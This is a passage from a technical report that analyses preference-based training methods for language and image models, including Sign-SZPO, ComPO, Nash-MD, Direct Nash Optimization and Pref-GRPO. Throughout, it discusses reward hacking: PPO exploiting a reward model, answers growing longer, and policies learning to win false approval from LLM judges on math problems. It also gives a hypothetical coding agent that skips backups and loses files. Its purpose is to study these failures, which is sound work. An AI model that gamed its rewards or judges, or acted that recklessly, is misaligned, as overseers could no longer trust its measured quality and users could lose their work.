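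The left side is how far the better policy's chance of winning exceeds one half, and the right side is a guaranteed positive margin. The paper's definition has "maximum" where this one has "smallest", but its proof works only with the smallest. Below the limit, the judge may favor the worse policy.

The limit is at most of order $H/\sqrt D$, so larger batches help, though people may struggle to average the quality of many outputs. The limit also depends on the link function. It is zero if the chance of winning rises linearly with the quality gap, because the average verdict then depends only on the average gap. A judge who reacts sharply to small differences reduces the number of votes needed but can raise the limit.

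The error bound for Sign-SZPO, this time on the length of the gradient and not its square, has four terms:

| Term | Source of the error | What reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $\sqrt{Hd/T}$ | Too few updates | More updates |
| $\mu d$ | The copy is too far away to reveal the local slope | A smaller perturbation |
| $\varsigma^{-1}(\sqrt{2/N})/\mu$ | Too few votes | More votes, a sharper judge or a larger perturbation |
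| $\varepsilon_D^*/\mu$ | Verdicts that favor the worse policy | Larger batches or a larger perturbation |

With the best choice of $\mu$, the bound becomes

$$\sqrt d\left(\sqrt{\frac HT} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{\sigma'(0)}\,N^{1/4}} + \sqrt{\varepsilon_D^*}\right),$$

where $\sigma'(0)$ is the slope of the link function at zero, or 1/4 for the Bradley–Terry model. Halving the voting error takes 16 times as many votes. The last term doesn't shrink at all with more updates or votes, so with small batches the guarantee stops improving at some point, however long training lasts.

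### When the assumed link function is wrong

Zhang and Ying tested Sign-SZPO on two simulated robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with policies of about 6,000 parameters. Every method started from a policy that imitated an expert. At each of 1,000 updates, a panel of 101 simulated judges compared one pair of trajectories. In half the experiments, the verdicts followed the logistic link function that ZPG, PPO's reward model and online DPO all assume. In the other half, the chance of winning rose linearly with the difference in return. Zhang and Ying also tested an evolution strategy, which mutates the policy at random and keeps whichever version the judges prefer. The table gives the average return over 50 runs.

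| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Evolution strategy | 169 | 224 | 1,858 | 1,443 |
| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| PPO with a reward model | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |

Changing the link function lowered Sign-SZPO's score by about 50 points on each robot, and ZPG's by about 390 on the first and 250 on the second. ZPG still did well because a wrong link function distorts the length of its steps more than their direction.

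The PPO result is the most relevant to the report's question. The policy kept raising the learned reward while its true return fell below where it started, which Zhang and Ying call reward hacking. ZPG and Sign-SZPO improved greatly from the same starting policy. Premises 1 and 2 predict this pattern, but the reward model was easy to exploit. Zhang and Ying fitted it once, before PPO began, using half of the method's trajectories, and didn't try an ensemble or refit the model as the policy changed.

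Dropping the reward model also wasn't enough to ensure good performance. On HalfCheetah, the evolution strategy, which fits no explicit or implicit reward model, did much worse than online DPO, which has an implicit reward. How an algorithm used the pairwise judgments mattered at least as much as whether it fitted a model to them.

The team used a single pair of runs per update, although the theory calls for large $N$ and $D$. They explain that these robots respond almost deterministically, so one run is a good guide to a policy's average return. A single sample is a less reliable guide for language models, because two answers to the same prompt can differ greatly in quality.

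### What the published rates cost

The next table evaluates the published rates at two parameter counts. It assumes that quality ranges from 0 to 1, so $H = 1$, and that the target is a squared gradient length of 0.1. It ignores constants and logarithms. Sign-SZPO has no published total, so its figures come from setting each term of the bound equal to the target.

| Method | Parameters | Updates | Judgments | Outputs in each judgment |
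| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ZPG | 100 | 1,000 | $10^{21}$ | 2 |
| ZPG | 1 billion | $10^{10}$ | $10^{77}$ | 2 |
| Sign-SZPO | 100 | 1,000 | $10^{9}$ | 2 million |
| Sign-SZPO | 1 billion | $10^{10}$ | $10^{30}$ | $2\times10^{20}$ |

A billion parameters is small for a current language model. A judge making a billion judgments per second would need about 30 trillion years to make $10^{30}$ judgments. Sign-SZPO needs fewer judgments than ZPG, but the judge must compare two enormous batches for each one.

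These are worst-case bounds, and the experiments used far fewer judgments. For a policy with 6,000 parameters, the Sign-SZPO rate gives about $2\times10^{14}$ judgments even with $H = 1$, while the robot experiments used about 100,000. The experiments didn't test whether the gradient had become small, so they don't show that the guarantee holds with so few judgments. They do show that useful improvement can come much sooner than the bounds suggest.

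Zhang and Ying respond to the cost objection by arguing that fine-tuning may have a much lower effective dimension. A pretrained network has far more parameters than it needs, and developers often get good results by adjusting it in relatively few directions. Their main evidence is MeZO, a 2023 method that fine-tunes language models without calculating gradients and, they report, performs competitively. But MeZO is only partial evidence for premise 4. As Zhang and Ying point out, it works where a computer can calculate the loss directly, whereas a judge returns noisy verdicts that become less informative as the two policies become more similar.

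The effective dimension would also have to be very low for the guarantee to be useful in practice. Even if only 1,000 directions mattered and the same formula applied to them, Sign-SZPO would need about a trillion judgments, each comparing two batches of 100 million outputs. The evidence that the method is practical therefore comes from experiments, which involved thousands of parameters at most.

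### ComPO's substitute for a judge

*ComPO* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applies comparison-based optimization to full-sized language models. It computes the comparisons from recorded judgments, which avoids the cost of a judge. A change to the network's weights counts as an improvement if it makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected answers less probable. ComPO belongs with methods that fit recorded comparisons because nobody judges the changed model's outputs.

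The test targets likelihood displacement, in which DPO makes even the preferred answers less probable. In the South African example, a change that multiplied the probability of the Ramaphosa answer by 0.9 and that of the Zuma answer by 0.5 would lower the DPO loss but fail ComPO's test.

ComPO tries many small random changes, marks each as a pass or a fail, and combines the marks into an update using the one-bit gradient estimation from the previous section. Chen and colleagues prove that, as with SCOBO, the number of tests grows only logarithmically with the number of parameters.

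The theorem assumes that some smooth hidden function $f$, representing the true goal of alignment, falls exactly when a change passes the test and has a gradient with few large entries. The requirement about passing is stronger than it looks. Take three settings of the weights with these average log probabilities:

| Setting | Preferred answers | Rejected answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | −10 | −10 |
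| B | −9 | −11 |
| C | −8 | −9 |

Moving from A to B passes, so $f$ must be lower at B than at A. Moving between A and C fails in both directions, because both probabilities rise or both fall, so $f$ must be equal at A and C. The same goes for B and C. This makes $f$ equal at A and B, which contradicts the first step. If a network can reach three such settings, no function satisfies the assumption.

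The reported test results also fit the assumption poorly. For a smooth function, nearly half of sufficiently small random changes should be improvements. In the extended 2026 version, Chen and colleagues report average pass counts between 242 and 591 for ten recorded pairs. If they used their usual 1,600 changes per update for models of this type, 15% to 37% of the changes passed. The theorem is therefore weak support for premise 4. It concerns a hidden objective that may not exist, and even if one does, the proof doesn't show that people would want it optimized.

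### ComPO's results on benchmarks

Unlike the version in the theorem, the practical version changes only the network's output layer, drops the smallest entries of each estimated update, and skips the update if too few changes pass. The team first ran DPO on pairs whose two answers had clearly different probabilities under the reference policy, then ran ComPO on just 100 of the remaining pairs. GPT-4 Turbo judged the results on two tests of chat answers, AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard. Only the AlpacaEval figures are corrected for length.

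| Model | AlpacaEval, DPO | AlpacaEval, with ComPO | Arena-Hard, DPO | Arena-Hard, with ComPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral-7B Base | 9.7% | 11.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
| Mistral-7B Instruct | 24.1% | 26.2% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Llama-3-8B Base | 4.1% | 5.4% | 12.1% | 12.1% |
| Llama-3-8B Instruct | 32.6% | 35.8% | 22.9% | 23.1% |

Chen and colleagues ran ComPO five times for each model and reported the best trial, which overstates its typical performance. They later reported that Mistral-7B Instruct averaged 25.0% on AlpacaEval over five runs, so the average gain over DPO was 0.9 points, compared with 2.0 in the best trial. ComPO also added between 0.8 and 2.1 points to models already trained with SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy.

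The drop on Arena-Hard may be due to shorter answers. ComPO reduced the average answer length of Mistral-7B Instruct from 513 to 468, and Arena-Hard tends to favor longer answers. The team considers this explanation likely but hasn't established it.

ComPO moved probabilities slightly in the intended direction in the reported Llama and Gemma examples. In one Llama run, the preferred answer became 3% more probable and the rejected answer 10% less probable. Chen and colleagues describe the Mistral results as mixed.

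The 2026 version adds unjudged samples from the current policy. As in Song and colleagues' hybrid method, it uses them only to estimate how far the policy has moved from the reference, and training takes smaller steps when the policy has moved too far. This change and the reuse of batches that had previously passed the test together raised Gemma-3-4B's AlpacaEval score from 40.0% to 42.6% and its Arena-Hard score from 57.7% to 63.7%.

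These gains are some evidence for a low effective dimension. For Mistral-7B, an update changes about 1.5 million parameters, or 0.02% of the network, but the team's cutoff largely determines that share. The output layer has 130 million parameters. The same cutoff would keep about 1.2% of the entries in a vector of random noise that size, and ComPO kept 1.18%. The small number of changed parameters therefore doesn't show that ComPO found the few that matter. The benchmark gains are better evidence, but they come from a test that a computer can run thousands of times without a judge.

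### No separate gold judge

None of these experiments uses a separate gold judge to measure how a direct method overoptimizes. In Zhang and Ying's robot simulations and the earlier grid experiment, the pairwise judgments are based on the same return used to score the final policy. Apart from random noise, the judge can't favor the wrong behavior, so premises 3 and 5 hold by design. Scoring by the true return showed that PPO exploited its reward model, but this method couldn't detect a policy exploiting the judge.

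The ComPO experiments use a separate evaluator, since the GPT-4 models that score the answers aren't used in the test that guides training. However, Chen and colleagues compare finished models and don't plot quality against the training signal or the KL divergence, so their results wouldn't show whether quality rose and then fell during training.

A small change to the robot simulations would provide the missing test for reward hacking. The judges could compare runs by a return that includes a bonus for some useless movement, while the final score leaves the bonus out. ZPG and Sign-SZPO estimate the slope of whatever return the judges use, so their convergence proofs would apply to the return with the bonus.

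## Win rates and preference games as training objectives

Zhang and Ying's algorithms, like Bradley–Terry reward models, assume that every output has a hidden quality score. Another line of work drops that assumption and trains the policy to win comparisons. This removes one source of error, because no set of scores can fit some sets of preferences. In the experiment that most strongly supports using pairwise judgments to avoid reward hacking, training on win rates also reduced the hacking, even when the win rates came from an ordinary reward model's scores. But the comparisons in this work still come from a learned model or a language-model judge, and rare, severe failures barely change a win rate.

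### Preferences that no scores fit

Munos and colleagues give an example with three people and three answers. One person ranks the answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B. Each person is consistent, but two out of three prefer A to B, two out of three prefer B to C, and two out of three prefer C to A. A reward model would have to score A above B, B above C, and C above A, which is impossible. If the data contain equally many comparisons of each pair, the best fit gives all three answers the same score and predicts a 50% preference in every pair, when the true figure is 67%.

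The fitted scores also depend on which pairs people compared. If people compare only A with B and B with C, the reward model puts A 0.69 points above B and B 0.69 points above C. It therefore predicts that people prefer A to C 80% of the time, when they actually prefer C 67% of the time. Munos and colleagues prove that this dependence on the data arises whenever no scores fit the preferences. A pairwise preference model can represent the cycle, though it would also have to extrapolate to A and C if its training data didn't include that comparison.

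Small changes in the population can greatly change the policy. Suppose 35%, 35% and 30% of people hold the three rankings, in the order above. B then has the highest fitted score, so a policy that maximizes the score without a KL penalty always gives B, although 65% of people prefer A to B. If the last two groups swap sizes, the same procedure always gives A.

It is unclear how often real preferences form cycles. Munos and colleagues note that researchers have long debated whether individuals have cyclic preferences at all.

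### The preference game

If no answer is best, developers need another goal. Munos and colleagues define one through a game between two policies. Each policy answers the same prompt, and its payoff is the probability that its answer wins. Write $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ for the probability that an answer from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$, averaged over prompts. The goal is the policy

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\,\min_{\pi'}\, P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

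which does as well as possible against its most difficult rival. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, so it is a Nash equilibrium. The game treats both players alike, so $\pi^*$ wins at least half the time against every rival.

With the 35%, 35% and 30% groups, the equilibrium policy gives A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each. A rival that always gives the same response, whether A, B or C, wins exactly half its comparisons with this policy. If the last two groups swap sizes, the equilibrium moves only to 30% A, 30% B and 40% C.

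The equilibrium isn't always this stable. If A and B are the only possible answers and a preference model estimates that A beats B 51% of the time, the equilibrium without a KL penalty always gives A, even though it should always give B if the true figure is 49%. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, note that existing methods treat the estimated preferences as the truth, so a policy can settle on answers whose lead is indistinguishable from noise. Their method instead looks for the policy with the best win rate under the least favorable preferences within a set distance of the estimate. On a summarization task, outside language-model judges preferred its outputs to those of a standard game-based method in five of six configurations. This worst-case objective plays the same role as pessimism in reward models, so preference games seem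 to need pessimism too.

When preferences contain no cycles, a preference game may have the same target as reward maximization. Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, prove that if the Bradley–Terry model holds and the policy is unrestricted, the policy with the highest average score also has the highest possible win rate against every rival. The two objectives can have different optimal policies only when preferences don't fit the model or when a KL penalty or some other limit restricts the policy.

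### Playing against oneself

Finding the most difficult rival at every step would be expensive. Self-play avoids this by using the policy as its own rival. At step $t$, the reward for an answer is its win rate against the current policy's answers:

$$r_t(x,y) = \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[P(y \succ y' \mid x)\big], \qquad \pi_{t+1}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_t(y \mid x)\,e^{r_t(x,y)/\eta}.$$

The update has the same form as the optimum in standard RLHF, but uses win rates instead of scores and the current policy instead of the fixed reference policy. A smaller $\eta$ gives larger steps.

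In the cyclic example, if the policy starts with equal probabilities, B has a win rate of 52%, A 50% and C 48%. With $\eta = 0.1$, the first update raises B's probability from 33% to 39%. A then has the highest win rate, because A beats B, so the next update favors A most. The policy can keep circling without settling. The average of all the policies approaches the equilibrium, but using that average would mean storing every policy.

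Munos and colleagues remove this problem with Nash-MD, in which the rival is a blend of the current policy and the reference policy. They prove that the latest policy itself approaches the equilibrium of a game with a KL penalty of weight $\tau$. After $T$ steps, its KL divergence from that equilibrium is at most $8/(\tau^2(T+1))$. For $\tau = 0.1$, about 8,000 steps guarantee a divergence of at most 0.1. The proof assumes exact win rates and a policy that can adjust each answer's probability separately, neither of which is true of a language model.

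Munos and colleagues also trained policies against several opponents on a summarization task. A learned preference model supplied the reward, and PaLM 2 Large judged the results. The policy trained against the fixed starting policy beat it 94% of the time, but won only 15% of comparisons with a standard RLHF policy. The policy trained against itself won 49% of those comparisons, and the one trained against the best blend of the two opponents won 60%. They say this isn't a fair comparison of preference games with reward-based training, because the two approaches used different learned models whose quality may differ.

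### Direct Nash Optimization

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, replace the reinforcement learning step of self-play with a loss like DPO's. For two answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, let $u$ be the gap between their implicit rewards, measured relative to the current policy $\pi_t$. The loss is

$$-\,p\log\sigma(u) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-u), \qquad p = \sigma\big(r_t(x,y_1) - r_t(x,y_2)\big).$$

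If $y_1$ wins 80% of its comparisons with the current policy's answers and $y_2$ wins 30%, then $p = \sigma(0.5) = 0.62$, and the loss is lowest at $u = 0.5$. Ordinary DPO treats the winner of each pair as certain, which corresponds to $p = 1$, so it keeps widening the gap.

If the win rates and the fit are exact, each new policy beats the previous one at least half the time. This isn't necessarily progress when preferences form a cycle, because A can replace B, C can replace A, and B can then replace C.

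Nobody can compute exact win rates for a language model, so Rosset and colleagues use an approximation. In each round, the policy writes five answers per prompt, and GPT-4-Turbo adds one of its own, then rates all six side by side on a six-point scale. The method keeps pairs in which the better answer scored at least 5 and the other scored clearly lower. It trains on these pairs with the standard DPO loss, using the policy from the start of the round as the reference.

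This practical version is a form of iterative DPO with carefully chosen pairs, and it loses most of what motivated the game. Ratings on a single scale can't form a cycle, so the pairs from any one prompt are always consistent with some ranking. Since win rates lie between 0 and 1, $p$ can't exceed $\sigma(1) = 0.73$, but the DPO loss uses 1 in its place. Rosset and colleagues justify the substitution by rescaling the rewards and keeping only pairs with a large difference in ratings.

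The method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-corrected win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0 from 10.8% to 22.6% in three rounds, compared with 19.5% for offline DPO. With ten times as many prompts and six rounds, the win rate reached 33.1%.

Other measures were less encouraging. The policy's answers grew from an average of 162 words to 671 after the first round, then fell to 361 after the second. Rosset and colleagues say such growth is widely suspected to be reward hacking and that they wished they could control it better. Accuracy on grade-school math fell from 63.5% to 54.2% over the three rounds, although the average over six reasoning tests rose. In the six-round run, the score on MT-Bench, another chat test, peaked at 7.42 out of 10 after the second round and ended at 6.97, while the AlpacaEval win rate roughly doubled. The drop could be noise, since MT-Bench has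 only 80 questions, but a falling score alongside a rising win rate is also consistent with overoptimization.

### The 2026 re-implementation

In 2026, Tsai and colleagues published an independent re-implementation with two other models, based on experiments from 2024. The win rates below are against GPT-4o and are corrected for length.

| Model | Win rate before | After three rounds | Average length before | After three rounds |
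| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 31.7% | 45.3% | 2,237 characters | 3,786 characters |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 6.8% | 18.4% | 1,375 characters | 7,506 characters |

The main problem is that GPT-4o filled every role except the student's: it wrote the teacher's answers, rated the candidates, served as the opponent in these comparisons and judged who won. Tsai and colleagues cite separate work that measured a judge's favoritism toward policies it helped train. This favoritism averaged about 24% when the same model generated the training data and judged the results, and 3% to 9% when the two models only belonged to the same family. Tsai and colleagues don't use these figures to correct their own results.

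They also compared the policies with an older model, GPT-4-0613, still using GPT-4o as the judge. Between the second and third rounds, Mistral's uncorrected win rate rose from 13% to 19% against GPT-4o and fell from 40% to 38% against the older model. The fall is about the size of the measurement error. It would be consistent with the policy adapting to GPT-4o in particular, but a single run isn't enough to establish that.

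Much of the gain seems to depend on the teacher's answers. In a separate set of runs, removing them lowered Llama's win rate from 43.9% to 37.0%. Offline DPO also achieved 37.0%, though with different data and a different amount of training. None of the experiments tested cyclic preferences. They provide evidence that repeated rounds of training with a strong teacher help, but little evidence about whether the preference game does.

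Zhang and Ranganath find that win-rate methods do worse in practice than their theory suggests because they are hard to optimize. They also find that how well the optimization goes predicts the results better than the choice of win-rate objective does.

### Rare disasters

Even a perfectly optimized win rate can favor the wrong policy when every verdict is correct. Suppose a cautious policy always produces outputs worth 0. A reckless policy produces outputs worth 1 in 90% of cases and −100 in the other 10%, like a coding agent that saves a little time by skipping backups and sometimes loses the user's files. Its average quality is

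$$0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times (-100) = -9.1.$$

A judge who always picks the better output prefers the reckless policy 90% of the time. A Bradley–Terry judge prefers an output worth 1 to an output worth 0 with probability 0.73 and almost never prefers a disaster, so the reckless policy wins about $0.9 \times 0.73$, or 66%, of comparisons. If these were the only two policies, the reckless one would be the equilibrium of the preference game under either judge, even if each disaster were ten times worse. Under Bradley–Terry, it would keep winning most comparisons until disasters made up 32% of its outputs.

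If a policy can avoid disasters without making its other outputs worse, it wins more often, and training on win rate favors it. The failure occurs when avoiding disasters does make other outputs worse. With a judge who always picks the better output, preventing a loss of 100 raises the win rate only as much as preventing a loss of 0.01, because each turns one defeat into one victory. Comparisons protect against exaggerated scores for the same reason, since the size of a difference doesn't affect who wins.

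Average score and win rate can also conflict, though more mildly, when no answer is disastrous. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three answers have Bradley–Terry scores of 0, 2.2 and 0.69. One policy gives the first answer two-thirds of the time and the second answer one-third of the time, for an average score of 0.73. Another policy always gives the third answer, so its average is only 0.69, but it beats the first policy in 50.5% of comparisons.

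Zhang and Ranganath prove that any evaluation that follows the preferences and weights each output by how often it occurs must average some increasing function of the preference probability $p$, so developers are choosing which function to average. The plain win rate averages $p$ itself, which can't fall below 0. Under the Bradley–Terry model, averaging the score is equivalent to averaging the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, which have no lower limit. In the example, the log-odds are 1 and −100, and their weighted average is −9.1, so this objective selects the cautious policy.

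That seems to favor keeping a reward model, although one fitted to comparisons might also fail to capture how bad the disaster is. The reckless policy is worse on average only if a disaster is more than 9 points worse than a cautious output. Suppose people compare disasters with cautious outputs 1,000 times, and the disaster loses every time. If the true gap were only 7 points, this result would still have a 40% chance of occurring, and the reckless policy would average +0.2. We therefore can't tell from these comparisons whether the policy is slightly good or terrible. Comparisons with outputs of intermediate quality would help a reward model, because it can add up several smaller gaps. A direct statement of how bad the disaster is would help more, but a pairwise judgment records only which output is preferred.

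### From image scores to win rates

The strongest experimental evidence that optimizing directly on pairwise judgments can avoid reward hacking comes from image generation. Wang and colleagues trained the image generator FLUX.1-dev with group relative policy optimization. For each prompt, the generator produces eight images, a reward model scores them, and training makes the images with above-average scores more likely. With one reward model, UnifiedReward, the scores kept rising while the images became unnaturally dark. With another, HPSv2, the colors became badly oversaturated, and image quality collapsed around step 160.

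Wang and colleagues then replaced the scores with each image's win rate within its group, as judged by a pairwise preference model. With this method, called Pref-GRPO, the images didn't drift toward either style during long training.

This change replaced both the form of the reward and the model that produced it. To separate the two effects, the team ran an ablation that kept UnifiedReward but used its scores only to decide which image in each pair wins. In the table below, UniGenBench and GenEval measure how well images follow their prompts, and PickScore, which the team didn't train on, measures image quality.

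| Training signal | UniGenBench | GenEval | PickScore |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 61.30 | 62.92 | 22.42 |
| UnifiedReward scores | 63.62 | 67.28 | 22.88 |
| Win rates from UnifiedReward scores | 64.32 | 68.13 | 22.91 |
| Win rates from the pairwise model | 69.46 | 70.53 | 23.02 |

Converting the scores to win rates substantially reduced the drift toward dark images, even though the reward model had the same flaws. The harm in this case therefore depended on how training used the scores as well as on the errors in them, which weakens premise 1, that the harm comes from errors in the fitted reward model. It also means developers can get some of the benefit without giving up the reward model.

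Pref-GRPO beat training on UnifiedReward scores by 5.84 points on UniGenBench, but the conversion to win rates accounts for only 0.70 of that gain. The other 5.14 points came with the switch to the pairwise model, which is also a learned network and may simply be better at judging images.

The evidence about the drift itself is mostly visual. Wang and colleagues show sample images but don't measure darkness or saturation, and even the score-trained generators received higher PickScore ratings than the original one. When Wang and colleagues randomly flipped 10% of the pairwise verdicts, Pref-GRPO's UniGenBench score fell only to 67.92. This was an easy test, however, because random errors don't favor any particular kind of image.

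### Why win rates might help

Wang and colleagues blame the drift on what they call illusory advantage. Group relative policy optimization turns each reward into an advantage by subtracting the group's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Similar images get similar scores, so the standard deviation is small, and dividing by it magnifies trivial differences. Win rates are spread between 0 and 1, so they supposedly avoid this problem.

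The arithmetic doesn't support that explanation. The table compares two groups of four images, one with closely spaced scores and one with an outlier. Both groups have the same win rates because their images rank in the same order.

| Close scores | Advantage | Scores with outlier | Advantage | Win rate | Advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.700 | −1.34 | 0.700 | −0.60 | 0 | −1.34 |
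| 0.701 | −0.45 | 0.701 | −0.58 | 1/3 | −0.45 |
| 0.702 | 0.45 | 0.702 | −0.55 | 2/3 | 0.45 |
| 0.703 | 1.34 | 0.800 | 1.73 | 1 | 1.34 |

The closely spaced scores produce the same advantages as the win rates. Win rates start with a larger spread, but normalization gives every group a standard deviation of 1, which removes that difference. Training therefore magnifies trivial differences between scores just as much after they are converted to win rates.

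The two methods differ when the scores are unevenly spaced. With the outlier, the top image gets an advantage of 1.73 from its score and 1.34 from its win rate. Training on scores makes the third image less likely, because the outlier pulls the average above that image's score, while training on win rates makes it more likely. The gap between the outlier's two advantages grows with group size. In a group of eight, its advantage can reach 2.65 with scores but only 1.53 with win rates.

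A more plausible explanation is therefore that win rates cap the reward for outliers. If one image has a feature that the reward model greatly overrates, training on scores concentrates on that image. Training on win rates gives it no more credit than any other winner and also rewards good runners-up. This would make the policy slower to find the reward model's worst errors.

Training on win rates would not remove the incentive to exploit learned reward models. Win rates depend only on how the scores rank the outputs, so they correct scores that are too high only when the ranking is right. If UnifiedReward ranks the darkest image first in every group, that image still gets the largest advantage.

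A simple experiment could test this explanation by keeping the scores and clipping the largest advantages. Wang and colleagues argue that clipping would only shrink the updates and leave the underlying tendency in place, but they don't report trying it.

### Pairwise rewards for text

Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance used a related cap for language models in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025). They trained a pairwise preference model on about 262,000 human comparisons. For each prompt, the model compares the policy's answer with a fixed anchor answer, and the reward is the estimated probability that the policy's answer is better. They average the estimates from both orderings of the two answers, so an answer identical to the anchor gets exactly 0.5.

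This reward levels off once an answer is clearly better than the anchor. Raising the quality gap from 0 to 1 increases the Bradley–Terry win probability from 50% to 73%, but raising it from 4 to 5 increases the probability only from 98% to 99%. Xu and colleagues argue that this keeps training from pushing the policy further on prompts where it already wins easily, where they expect it to exploit the reward. The curve is equally flat for answers much worse than the anchor, so the reward also barely distinguishes a bad answer from a disastrous one.

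The pairwise model predicted human preferences somewhat better than an ordinary reward model, with 69.5% accuracy against 65.8% on data similar to the training data and 74.4% against 70.9% on data unlike it. Policies with 70 billion parameters averaged 52.3 on the company's internal tests when trained with the pairwise reward and 50.9 when trained with the ordinary one. Results on public tests were mixed. The pairwise policy scored 4.0 points higher on the reasoning test KOR-Bench and 3.0 higher on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, but 1.5 lower on the coding test LiveCodeBench.

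Xu and colleagues attribute the improvement in reasoning mainly to less reward hacking, but they don't measure hacking directly, and a more accurate preference model could have produced the same gains. They also don't run the equivalent of the image ablation, with an ordinary reward model's scores converted to win probabilities against the anchor. They mention earlier work that applied a sigmoid to an ordinary reward model's centered scores to reduce hacking.

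An ordinary reward model still affected Xu and colleagues' results because it chose the anchor, the opposing answer, as the best of $n$ answers from the starting model. In tests on a smaller model, the trained policy's average score rose from 39.2 to 41.7 as $n$ grew from 1 to 30, then fell to 41.2 at $n = 50$. They attribute the decline to the reward model's top scores becoming less reliable as $n$ grows. The differences are small, but they follow the familiar best-of-$n$ pattern, here in the choice of anchor.

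Capping a pairwise reward doesn't prevent reward hacking by itself. Reflection AI's reward for beating an anchor answer had a fixed maximum, and the policy still learned to game it. In other experiments, policies have exploited pairwise language-model judges more thoroughly.

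## When the judge prefers the wrong answer

Premise 5 is that the judge prefers the answers developers want. In the dueling bandit example this was false, and a learner with no regret settled on the flattering answer. Recent experiments suggest that the premise is often false, at least when the judge is a language model. Policies trained on such a judge's verdicts learn to win verdicts they don't deserve, with or without a fitted reward model, and asking the judge to compare two answers doesn't prevent this. The evidence about human judges is weaker, because the policies usually weren't trained directly on people's judgments.

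### Errors that average out and errors that don't

Suppose a judge's impression of an output $y$ is

$$u(y) = q(y) + b(y) + \varepsilon,$$

where $q$ is the true quality, $b$ is a bias that is the same every time the judge sees that output, and $\varepsilon$ is a random error that changes with every query. Asking $n$ times and averaging divides the variance of $\varepsilon$ by $n$ but leaves $b$ unchanged. Training on the average therefore raises $q + b$, and if $b$ is easier to raise than $q$, most of the gain will be bias.

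Suppose two judges each get 20% of pairs wrong. The first makes its mistakes at random, so a majority vote over nine queries is wrong on only 2% of pairs. The second is wrong about the same pairs every time, so nine queries still leave 20% wrong. Testing the judges with one query per pair wouldn't reveal this difference. They differ even more during training, because the policy determines which pairs the judge compares. If the second judge's errors all favor one kind of answer, the policy can produce more of that kind until most of the verdicts are wrong.

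The main experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, by a team at Google DeepMind, shows that averaging a judge's votes does little to correct its bias. A policy based on Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition-style math problems, and a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, voted eight times on whether each solution was correct. The reward was the share of favorable votes. In the runs without a debating opponent, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The team also found that learning to convince the judge carried over to new problems more easily than learning to solve them. They suggest this is because a judge's flaws may be much the same on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific.

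Studies seem to disagree about whether systematic bias or random noise in training labels does more harm. *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System* (2025) trained a model to combine several judges' scores and found that consistent bias in the human ratings did more damage than random noise. But *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) found that a systematic shift in the labels barely hurt reward models, while their average score on a standard test fell from 0.804 to 0.722 as the share of random labels rose from 25% to 75%.

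This is probably because a uniform shift doesn't change the ranking of outputs, but a preference for flattery does. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* argues that reward models are likely to learn this kind of bias, because neural networks tolerate a lot of random label noise but not consistent errors in one direction.

### Judge hacking without a reward model

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, trained Qwen3 models on GSM8K math problems without a separate reward model. The policy wrote four answers to each question. The same model then judged separately whether each answer was correct, without seeing the reference solution. Each DPO training pair combined an answer the judge accepted with one it rejected. In the main experiment, the policy had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low.

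After two rounds of DPO, the 4-billion-parameter model's judge accepted 94% of the model's answers, up from 72%, but the model's accuracy went from 21% to 20%. In a control run, Zhou chose the winning answers by checking them against the reference instead. Accuracy then rose by about three points and the judge's acceptance rate was not inflated, so the judge's verdicts caused the failure, not DPO.

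If $a$ is the policy's accuracy, the judge's acceptance rate is

$$a \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{correct}) + (1-a) \times P(\text{accept} \mid \text{wrong}).$$

The last probability, the judge's false-positive rate, rose from 65% to 91% even when the judge was an unchanged copy of the original model. The number of wrong answers barely changed, but the new ones were more convincing. A judge's error rate measured before training can therefore be much lower than its error rate afterward.

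The formula also implies that acceptance can exceed accuracy by at most $1 - a$, so the potential gap is largest when the policy starts out getting most answers wrong. For a policy that started at 21% accuracy, the limit was 79 points and the measured gap was 74. When the policy could reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy and the gap was only 9 points.

Adding judges gave only limited protection, as is also true of ensembles of reward models. After training, models from other families also accepted more of the policy's wrong answers. A panel of three models from different families, which had to agree unanimously to accept an answer, still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. When Zhou used the panel's verdict as the training signal, the figure reached 73%. A larger judge not used in training went from accepting 56% of wrong answers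 to accepting 85%.

This kind of hacking isn't inevitable. With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, it appeared in three of five runs.

### Judges that reason before they score

Hacking is easy to detect in math because every answer is right or wrong. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) studied general instruction following, where no program can check the result. They followed the design Gao and colleagues used to study overoptimization, but with a much stronger gold judge, the open-weight reasoning model gpt-oss-120b.

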